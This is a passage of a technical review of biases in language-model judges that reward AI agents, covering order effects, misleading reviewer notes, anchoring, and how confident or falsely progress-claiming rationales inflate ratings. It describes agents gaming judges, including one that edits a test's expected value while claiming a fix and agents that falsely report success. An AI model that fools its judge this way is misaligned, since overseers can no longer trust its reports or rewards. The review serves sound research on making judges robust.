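In an example with invented numbers, A is the guessed change to the discount code, with a long and confident explanation, and B is reading the discount file, with one plain sentence. A is worse, so $q = -0.10$. Its longer text adds $f = +0.20$ to its lead, and being first adds $b = 0.15$ to either action's lead. With A first, A leads by $-0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.25$. With B first, B leads by $0.10 - 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.05$. The winner changes with the order, and averaging the two results still puts A, the worse action, ahead by 0.10.

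Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove a matching result for log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the judge picks A and the probability that it picks B. Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the judge's underlying preference, and half the difference between the two orders gives the position bias. The proof assumes that position is the judge's only bias. If the judge also favors long explanations, the recovered preference reflects length as well as quality.

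The result of averaging a judge's preferences over both orders also depends on whether we average probabilities or log-odds. Suppose a judge's log-odds for A would be 1 without position bias, a probability of 0.73, and the bias adds 3 when A is listed first and subtracts 3 when A is listed second. The two orders then give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12. Their average, 0.55, still favors A, but by less than the unbiased probability does. Averaging the log-odds instead would return 0.73.

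A method that takes less compute is to show each pair once, in random order. This removes positional bias only on average. Each comparison still contains $+b$ or $-b$, but randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, which tends to cancel over many updates. *ARBOR* (2026), which rewards search agents partly by comparing their trajectories as win, tie or loss, uses this method and describes it as eliminating positional bias.

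Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reduce order bias. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a judge read a whole set of reasoning traces three times without reshuffling, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. With five candidates, an auditor can use five rotations instead of all 120 possible orders. The rotations put each candidate in each position once, which is enough to cancel a bonus that depends only on position.

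### How strongly order affects current judges

The clearest evidence about agents comes from tool choice. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models lists of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and had them pick one. They used ten such lists with 100 requests each, and repeated every request five times with the list rotated. Their measure of position bias is

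$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left|P_k - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

where $P_k$ is the share of choices that fell on position $k$. It is 0 if order has no effect and 0.8 if the model always picks the same position. The results ranged from 0.168 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If one position took the whole surplus, 0.504 would mean that the model chose it about 70% of the time instead of 20%.

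In the same experiment, the models still favoured particular tools after results were averaged over the rotations, with scores between 0.249 and 0.370 on the same kind of measure. Since any of the tools could do the job, most of this preference plausibly belongs to the feature term $f$. The best single predictor of the preference was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request.

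These were an agent's own choices rather than a judge's ratings, and the models are now at least a year old. But picking one call from a list is similar to ranking candidate actions as a judge. Position had more influence when no tool was a clear favourite. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews a consistent finding, that position bias is strongest when candidates are close in quality. Candidates sampled from one agent at one step will often be close in quality.

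Judges of whole trajectories can be much less affected by order. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared runs by coding agents in both orders on five aspects, such as tool use and the final result. The differences between Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Haiku 4.5 were 0.37 to 0.51 in favour of Opus, and the effect of order never exceeded 0.03. The order effect reached 0.04 for two sets of runs by the same model, GLM-5.1. The judge had an advantage over most step judges because it also read a separate written review of each run and was told to base its comparison mainly on those reviews.

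The AgentLens figures are also averages over many tasks, so a preference for the first run on some tasks could offset a preference for the second on others. Yagubyan found a similar pattern with written answers. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first-listed answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall bias, but when each question was tested separately, order had a significant effect on 24 of them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first-listed answer on 21 of the 29.

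Formal proofs allow a stricter test, because a program can check which proof is correct. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 9.8%, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of content. GPT-4o leaned toward the second proof. A judge can also be consistent across orders without being accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same verdict in both orders 98.4% of the time and was wrong every time.

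Judges vary so widely that an auditor has to measure the one in use. The web-agent benchmark WebPRMBench has suitable material for testing judges that compare single actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes each item as containing a task, the current page, one preferred action and four rejected ones. An auditor could present every preferred action once in first place and once in second. The result would matter for performance as well as training, since *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) uses comparative judges to choose an agent's actions during a task.

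### Averaging the orders or declaring a tie

A common convention, stated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept a verdict if it is the same in both orders and record a tie otherwise. In the notation above, the verdicts differ whenever $b$ is larger than the size of $q + f$. The tie rule therefore discards comparisons in which the judged gap is small, while averaging keeps them.

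Three invented cases show what this means for training. First place is worth 0.15 in all of them.

| True difference $q$ | Feature difference $f$ | A's lead, listed first | A's lead, listed second | Average | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 | A by 0.10 (wrong) | Tie |
| +0.10 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.05 | A by 0.10 (right) | Tie |
| −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.15 | A by 0.30 (wrong) | A wins (wrong) |

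The top row is the earlier example, where the tie rule prevents averaging from rewarding the guessed edit. In the middle row, A is better, so the tie rule discards a correct preference. The judge's outputs are identical in these two rows, so no rule that uses only those outputs can treat them differently. In the bottom row, the feature difference is large enough that the judge prefers the wrong action in both orders, so the tie rule has no effect. This case is more serious for training because an agent can't choose where its action appears in the prompt but can learn to write longer explanations.

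Averaging has an advantage only if the judge returns a graded preference. If it just names a winner, one verdict for A and one for B average to a tie.

With a graded judge, labelled pairs can help the auditor choose between averaging the scores from the two orders and recording a tie. The auditor takes the pairs on which the orders disagree and counts how often the average picks the better action. If it does so 70% of the time, averaging recovers information. Near 50%, the average adds only noise, and below 50%, the features the judge prefers are outweighing quality on close pairs, so a tie is safer.

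### What ties cost in training

If there are only two candidates and they tie, they get equal rewards, which give the training procedure no information about which to prefer. A larger group can recover some of that information. Suppose the judge sees four actions with apparent values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and being listed first again adds 0.15. The first and second actions tie, and so do the second and third. Counting a tie as half a win, the four win rates are 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 and 0, which are still in the right order because each action is also compared with the others. But if the apparent values were 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, every pair would tie and all four actions would get the same reward.

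Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often such losses occur and how well the trained models performed in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers per question. A judge, either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger model that took no part in training graded the results.

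Ties were measured as the share of answer pairs with equal rewards and the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) tie, but the group still provides some signal because its rewards are not all equal.

Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. Models trained with the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, though most of the gains were small. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less closely with three stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did, so a somewhat less accurate judge could still provide a more useful reward.

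However, more ties did not always mean a worse model. The table shows two changes to the judge's instructions, both tested in training Qwen3-1.7B. One had the judge check all the criteria in a single call, and the other had it give its verdict without a written critique.

| Judge and subject | Instructions | Tied pairs | Groups with no signal | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 |
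| Qwen 3B, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 |

Ties roughly doubled in both cases, but the trained model got worse only in the first. Checking all the criteria at once also made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, especially toward criteria early in the list, so the judge's errors may have done more harm than the training signal lost to ties. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single training run per setting.

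These ties arose when separately scored answers received equal rewards, not when a judge reversed its preference after a swap. The models were also answering questions, not acting as agents. Equal rewards within a group would still teach an agent nothing, because of how GRPO computes advantages, but the amount of learning lost may differ. Ties from order disagreement occur on the pairs that are hardest for the judge to separate, and where those pairs differ mainly in length or tone, the agent would lose little by not learning from them.

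## Effects of earlier steps, layout and other reviewers' verdicts

A judge may rate the same action differently depending on the order of the candidates and on what else the prompt contains, such as earlier steps, a view of the current page or files, previous ratings, and notes from other reviewers. The designer decides what to include, and each item can inform the judge or bias it.

### How many earlier steps to show

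Suppose the agent in the shop example reads the discount file at step 2, finds that a seasonal discount has expired, and removes it from the code at step 10. A judge shown only steps 7 to 9 may take the edit for a guess and rate it 4 instead of the 8 it would give after seeing the whole run, which includes the reason for the edit. The short window would bias the judge against any action that relies on older information, and an agent trained on these ratings could learn to reread files just before editing them.

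A short window also hides loops. If the agent keeps repeating the same five steps, a judge that sees only three of them can't notice the repetition. The full log solves both problems, but it takes more compute to process and contains more remarks that could sway the judge.

None of the studies below varied only the number of earlier steps shown, so an auditor has to measure that effect. One way is to have the judge rate the same actions with 3, 10 and all earlier steps shown, then check whether showing fewer steps lowers the ratings mainly for actions that depend on the omitted steps.

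### Text, screenshots and summaries

The published comparisons mostly concern the form of the record. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents for success, unwanted side effects and repetitive loops, then compared language-model judges' verdicts with those labels. In one test, GPT-4o mini judged runs with and without two views of the final page, a screenshot and an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). Precision in the table is the share of runs passed by the judge that the experts also considered successful.

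| View of the final page | Precision on success | Successful runs recognised | Loops recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

Seeing the final page helped the judge recognise successful runs, but with a screenshot it missed most of the loops. The loops it did flag were more often real (92% with the screenshot, 78% with neither view), so the screenshot seems to have raised its threshold for flagging them. This could matter for a judge that rates individual steps, because a repeated click can look reasonable on the current page and wasteful only when compared with earlier steps. For the other three models that judged with either view, switching between the tree and the screenshot changed precision by less than 2 points.

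A summary shortens the log but adds the errors of the model that writes it. Lù and colleagues also tested an existing design in which the judge reads a model's descriptions of how each page differs from the one before. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, precision was 52.5% with this design and 67.7% with the final accessibility tree. The two designs also used different prompts and rating scales, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

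In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that the last screenshot alone omits crucial intermediate steps, while the full set can exceed what the judge model can process. Their judge, WebJudge, instead lists the task's requirements, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and keeps those that reach a threshold. It bases its verdict on the selected screenshots, the requirements and the list of actions. On Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts about 85% of the time, substantially more than earlier designs.

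If the relevance model drops a screenshot that shows a mistake, such as the agent picking the wrong date, the judge can't find the mistake. A judge that rates individual steps would also need a different criterion for selecting screenshots, since a screenshot can matter for the next action without being evidence that the task is complete.

Newer models don't always benefit from more views either. Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026) let judges use tools to inspect the environment a run had left behind. Tool access raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 13 points for both models tested. But on Word tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 76.9 with screenshots, 72.2 with accessibility trees and 54.5 with both. Gemini 3 Flash also did worst with both. The benchmark has only 24 Word runs, so a few verdicts could account for much of the drop. On Excel tasks, both models did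 best with the two views together.

Layout can also reveal which model produced a run. Shi and colleagues had file and database runs from several models and converted them to a single template to reduce this source of bias.

All of these figures are for verdicts on whole runs, where the judge could usually see the final state. A step judge would instead see the page or files as they were just before the proposed action.

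### One false note from a reviewer

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that can gather their own evidence stick to it when a note in the prompt contradicts it. The four judges had the agent's full trajectory and, depending on the task, tools to run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The runs came from five datasets: database tasks, file tasks and web research from AJ-Bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified.

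Each judge first rated a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then rated the run three more times with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Average over five datasets | Lowest | Highest | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with misleading notes |
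|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36% | 48% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 12% | 77% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6% | 48% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3% | 27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 40% matches the average for Opus, which was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The figure reached 77% on one dataset, but that is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet may be less robust than it looks, because Sonnet 4.6 also produced the command-line and software runs, and a judge may favor its own model's work.

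The last column counts only notes that contradicted a correct verdict. When notes also contradicted the wrong verdicts, the judges corrected some of their mistakes. Sonnet's accuracy then stayed at about 75%, while Opus's still fell to 62.3%.

Brown and colleagues don't report how many majority verdicts would have changed on a second set of readings without a note, so some of these flips may be noise. They also tested a weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Noise would affect both figures, so the stronger wording probably accounts for most of the 20-point difference.

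### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

To see how the note changed the judges' behaviour, the researchers had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each reversed reading with the same judge's reading without the note. The models sorted the reversals into three categories by majority vote, with Opus deciding ties.

In cases of over-trust, the judge finds the right answer but still gives the verdict in the note. Without the note, one judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database and marked the run as a pass, with a stated confidence of 0.99. When given the note, it confirmed the same 200 records but marked the run as a fail, writing that it deferred to the expert.

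When a judge hallucinates, it invents evidence or a requirement to support the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but failed the run after speculating that the real test would check a different folder.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops before the decisive check. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created its own table with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the original tables and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, the judge never looked at those tables and gave 95.

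Over-trust made up 67 to 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges, while the open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly over the three categories. Human annotators who classified 97 of the flips also found mostly over-trust (73%), followed by under-investigation (18%) and hallucination (9%). The models labelled 26 of the same flips as hallucination, while the annotators labelled 9, so the paper's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

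More tools or time could help a judge that investigates too little, but an over-trusting judge already has the evidence. The Claude judges flipped slightly more often when they took more turns to investigate. The number of turns wasn't experimentally controlled, and harder cases may both take longer and flip more easily, so this doesn't show that investigating made the judges worse.

A step judge could be more vulnerable than these judges were, because it can inspect the files before the action but can't test a note's claim about what the action will lead to. Brown and colleagues suspect that verdicts flip less often when the judge can check them directly, although they didn't measure this.

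### Wording, source and direction

For a finer measurement, the researchers had Sonnet read failed runs and mark which of seven or nine error types each contained. They then added a note claiming that the errors were present and measured what share of the previously unmarked types Sonnet now marked. If Sonnet marked two of seven types without the note and two more with it, the note's effect was two out of five, or 40%.

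Telling the judge in a note that the errors were present had an effect of 46 to 65%, depending on the grammar of the sentence, while only asking it to check for them had an effect of 22 to 24%. The effect also varied with the note's supposed source: 80% for a domain expert, 69% for a reviewer, 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. It was 62% when the note used "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly". These figures measure changes in Sonnet's answers, not its mistakes, because the researchers had no trusted labels for the individual error types.

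In the pass-or-fail test, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five datasets. On the file tasks, for example, the rates were 50% for claims of failure and 18% for claims of success. The software repairs were the exception, with rates of 21% and 36%. If ratings of coding steps follow the same pattern as the software repairs, a mistaken favourable note would do more harm than a mistaken unfavourable one, and training would reward bad edits.

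### What a warning can and can't fix

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Sonnet. The first was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable, with an instruction to judge from the evidence. The second made the judge list the task's requirements and cite evidence for each. The third was instructions distilled from the judge's past runs. The fourth was a second review that overturned any fail verdict that cited no specific failure.

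| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Instructions from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second review of fail verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning reduced harmful flips the most, but it also removed more than half of the helpful ones. These reductions are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the researchers wrote the warning and the instructions knowing what kind of note the judge would face. The lost corrections also matter less than they seem to, because only a third of the helpful flips across the four judges came from a new check that the note had prompted. In the rest, the judge either deferred to a note that happened to be right or reinterpreted the same evidence.

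The warning's value depends on how good the notes are. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 runs and always receives a note that contradicts its verdict. Without the warning, at the rates in the table, the notes cause 13.5 new errors and 7.5 corrections, a net loss of 6 correct verdicts. With the warning, the net loss is 0.75.

Now suppose that the reviewer is right 90% of the time, independently of the judge. The note then contradicts 7.5 correct verdicts and 22.5 wrong ones. If the same flip rates apply, the judge gains about 5.4 correct verdicts without the warning and 2.3 with it. Even the larger gain brings the judge to only about 80 correct verdicts out of 100, while the reviewer alone would have been right on 90. Showing the note to the judge is therefore a poor way to use a good reviewer. The designer can instead keep the note out of the prompt and combine the two verdicts afterwards,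 weighting each according to its past accuracy.

### Earlier scores as anchors

An earlier score can influence a judge as a reviewer's note can, even without any explanation of what was wrong. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was chosen at random from below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it contained no information about the text.

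Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings in this condition than with no such data, by between 0.03 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.71 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The share of ratings that reached the acceptance threshold fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Ratings dropped much less for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for summaries, factual answers or creative writing (about 0.3). The score may not explain the whole effect, because the prompt also labelled the text as a revision and gave the attempt number.

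On one summarisation text, GPT-4.1's rating dropped by 0.43 when the prompt included the earlier score. The drop was 0.63 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 0.46 when it instead warned the model to ignore the score. The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories with human-verified labels. When the prompt contained a wrong earlier label, 10.2% of the verdicts that had been correct without it changed to that label. With the warning, 4.3% did, and overall accuracy was the same with and without the earlier label.

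### When the earlier ratings are the judge's own

Designers often show a step judge its own earlier ratings by accident. If the judge runs as one long conversation alongside the agent, its replies about steps 1 to 9 are still in the prompt when it rates step 10. Earlier ratings could help it use the scale consistently, and Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores sometimes improved calibration. But the judge's earlier ratings could also pull the new one toward them.

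A simple model shows what this would do to training. Let $J$ be the rating the judge would give without seeing earlier scores, $a$ the average of those scores, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull:

$$J_{\text{seen}} = (1-\lambda)\,J + \lambda a$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.2, for example, a step worth 8 would be rated 7.0 after steps with an average rating of 3, and 8.2 after steps with an average rating of 9. The agent would get a different reward for the same action because of what it did before.

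Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this would give the agent a reason to earn high ratings early to raise the later ones. MONA removes that incentive, but the later ratings are still distorted. The distortion cancels if training compares only candidate actions proposed at the same point in the same run. All the candidates then share the same $a$, so subtracting the group mean removes $\lambda a$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1-\lambda$. The distortion doesn't cancel when the group consists of separate runs with different histories.

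The anchoring study supports this model only in part. Its earlier scores were for a supposed previous version of the same text, whereas a step judge's earlier ratings are for different actions. The study's earlier scores were also all low, so it doesn't show whether high scores raise ratings. The effect wasn't always proportional to the earlier score. On the summarisation text, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by 0.27, but on a creative-writing text the size of the score made almost no difference. The small effect on code reviews suggests that ratings of code edits may move less than other ratings.

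An auditor can test whether earlier ratings influence a particular judge by having it rate the same step with those ratings removed, raised by 3 points and lowered by 3 points, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each rating and supply the earlier steps without their scores.

### Labels that judges don't mention

Labels in a log that aren't verdicts, such as the name of the model that ran the task, can also bias a judge. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a supposed author or date, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

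GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labels dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950. Gemini also preferred the answer labeled as newer, but less strongly. Some other differences were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

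Neither judge's explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judges' explanations sometimes included deference to the expert as a reason, so reading explanations can reveal some bias. But an explanation that omits a label doesn't show that the label had no effect, so the auditor has to swap the labels and compare the verdicts.

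In these tests, models that are now more than a year old chose between finished texts. The finding is still a reason to remove model names from agent logs, since a step judge doesn't need them. Dates are harder to remove because they can be relevant. For example, an agent that relies on outdated documentation may deserve a lower rating.

### Notes from the pipeline and text from the agent

Reviewers' notes and earlier scores normally come from the pipeline, the software that runs the agent and assembles the judge's prompt. The agent can't raise its reward through notes that don't depend on its actions. But it writes much of the prompt itself, including its rationale, code comments and file names. If some of that text raises ratings, training can teach the agent to write more of it.

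Brown and colleagues tested whether a note's effect depends on its location by moving the same note around the prompt. On the same scale of newly marked error types, its effect on Sonnet was 77% in the system prompt, which contains the judge's standing instructions, 66% in a user message after the trajectory, and 43% in a message from the agent's side inside the trajectory. Repeating the note in 25 messages inside the trajectory had no greater effect (42%).

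So text in the agent's part of the prompt had a little over half the effect of a system instruction. But this note alleged errors, and an agent in training would benefit from the opposite claim. Favourable and unfavourable claims had unequal effects in the pass-or-fail test, so the 43% is only a rough guide to the potential effect of favourable text.

An agent's claims can also end up in the judge's instructions. Suppose the agent writes that it has fixed the basket total and checked the result, when it has only changed the expected value in the test. If a summarising model accepts this, the judge may read in its instructions that an automated checker found the problem fixed. The claim then appears in a more influential place and is attributed to a more credible source. No experiment here measured this combination, but the results on source and placement make it plausible that the agent's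 wording affects its reward this way. Designers can prevent this by basing summaries and screening notes only on tool outputs and recorded changes.

One change to the pipeline can remove a reviewer's note, but it is harder to remove everything the agent wrote, because comments, file names and search queries are part of the action the judge has to rate.

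## Whether to show the judge the agent's stated reasons

The agent's rationale is the only part of its text that a designer can leave out of the judge's prompt without changing the action. In the shop example, suppose the agent opens a file of last year's seasonal prices. Without an explanation, this step looks irrelevant, and the judge might rate it 4. If the agent writes that the expected total of 95 may depend on an expired discount, the purpose is clear, and the judge might rate the step 8. But the agent can also change the discount code on a guess and write that it has traced the error to that line. If the judge accepts this claim as evidence, it will rate the guess as highly as a real diagnosis.

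Farquhar and colleagues allow a MONA agent to explain its action before the overseer assigns approval. They think this leaves the motivation for MONA intact but can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The explanation is part of the same step as the action, so myopic training doesn't remove the reward for persuasive wording.

### The same actions with different reasons

*Gaming the Judge* measured how much the wording can matter. In its first experiment, two web agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 tasks such as booking and shopping. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to write confidently and treat problems as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but the two judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points, respectively. Both also gave it a much higher success rate than the plain agent. An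 instruction about tone can also change what an agent does, so the runs may have differed in more than wording.

The second experiment removed that problem. The researchers took 800 recorded runs on 659 web tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasons at every step, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges rated both versions. Changing only the tone typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V; GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to 56%. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were less affected, with increases of about 7.5 points, although that still more than doubled o4-mini's low rate. Judges with similar F1 scores on the original runs differed widely in how much the rewritten reasons changed their ratings.

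In one run, the user wanted a hotel from 30 March and the agent clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, failed the run because of the date, but passed it when the agent's stated reasons included a false claim that the date was right. Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of such errors. When the researchers gave GPT-4o text descriptions instead of screenshots, false claims of progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

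In this experiment, judges rated whole runs in which every rationale had been rewritten. A step judge rates one action, so a single misleading rationale gives it less false text to read, but it can't compare a claim of progress with later screenshots, as a judge of whole runs can. The direction of the effect is plausibly the same for step judges, but the percentages probably aren't. A model was also instructed to write the misleading rationales, so the experiment doesn't show that training would lead an agent to write them.

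### Hiding the reasons or warning the judge

Removing the agent's original, honest reasons from the prompt lowered recall, the share of successful runs that a judge passes, for many of the judges. The drop was as large as 13 points, for o4-mini. *Gaming the Judge* attributes this to judges misreading actions when they lack context. A step judge could lose more recall, because it also lacks the later steps that would show what an odd-looking action was for.

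The researchers also warned the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning. With the warning, false claims of progress raised the false positive rate by 3 points instead of 7.5 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by 18 instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 32 instead of 36 for Pixtral-12B. But across the judges, strong warnings and removing the reasons each lowered recall by 10 to 20 points, and the judges with the fewest false positives also recognised the fewest real successes. The researchers conclude that such measures make judges stricter without helping them tell real progress from invented progress.

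In a hypothetical example, a judge scores two successful runs 8 and 6, and two failed runs 7 and 4. It passes anything above 5, so the failed run that scored 7 passes. If a warning raises the threshold to 7.5, that run no longer passes, but neither does the successful run that scored 6. The judge still ranks the failed run above that successful one. A more discerning judge would have lowered the failed run's score without changing the successful run's.

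When a step judge supplies rewards, the warning helps only if it lowers the ratings of badly supported actions more than those of other actions. If it takes one point off every rating, the change cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and the agent's training stays the same.

Recall may also have dropped because the warned judge ignored true reasons along with false ones, which would make the warning partly equivalent to hiding the reasons. An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the warning changes how the judge ranks labelled steps or only its average rating.

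More computation helped somewhat. With a majority vote over four readings, a confident tone raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about 23% in relative terms, and with 32 readings by 15%. False claims of progress raised it by 93% with four readings and still by 84% with 32. Majority voting can remove a weak influence but amplify a strong one. If tone raises the chance that a single reading passes a failed run from 10% to 30%, the majority will still reject the run almost every time. If a false claim raises that chance from 40% to 70%, the majority will pass the run almost every time, given enough readings.

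Newer judges do better on a related test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a correct answer in tentative language and a wrong one in assertive language. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time, with or without a warning about confident phrasing. The warning raised accuracy from 92.4% to 96.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 92.8% to 96.4% for Gemma 4 26B. Greater strictness can't explain those gains, because the judge had to pick one of the two answers. But the wrong answer was always the confident one, so a judge could have improved just by preferring tentative answers. The questions were also factual, and a judge that already knows a fact has little need to rely on the wording. No judge can look up whether an agent's next edit will work.

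### The penalty for admitting uncertainty

Besides being swayed by confident wording, a judge can mark down an agent for stating its doubts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took human-labeled answers and added phrases of confidence or doubt without changing the facts. The judges had a reference answer and decided whether each answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted.

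| Judge | No added phrase | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Phrases of doubt in the answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by 19 points and reduced Llama 3 8B's correct verdicts by almost half, though GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose slightly. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on neutral and confident answers and 87.0% on doubtful ones. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

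Confident wording did no better than neutral wording with any of the five judges in the table. This seems to conflict with *Gaming the Judge*, where a more confident tone raised the pass rate. But the baseline there was the agents' original reasons, which could contain doubts and reports of trouble that a confident rewrite removes or softens. Some of the increase may therefore have come from removing or softening admissions that judges would have penalised, rather than from the confident tone.

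All five judges are old, and Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty has shrunk for factual answers. It may persist where the judge has no answer to check against. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models assess confident and hedged versions of interview answers with the same technical content. Llama 70B praised five confident answers for exceptional competence or deep understanding, and found a clear understanding in none of the hedged ones. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by at most 2 points under one judging procedure and by 8 to 14 under another. An auditor should therefore run this test with the exact prompt that training will use.

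However, a hedge in an agent's rationale can be relevant to the rating. An agent that writes "I haven't checked whether the discount expired" before editing the code has disclosed a weakness in the step, and a lower rating is fair. The judge is biased if it rates the same unchecked edit higher when the agent omits that sentence. Training on such ratings would discourage the disclosure, which an overseer needs more than most of what the agent writes.

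### Reports of success that never happened

The false claims in *Gaming the Judge* came from a rewriting model, but agents also make false claims unprompted. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund that isn't in the database.

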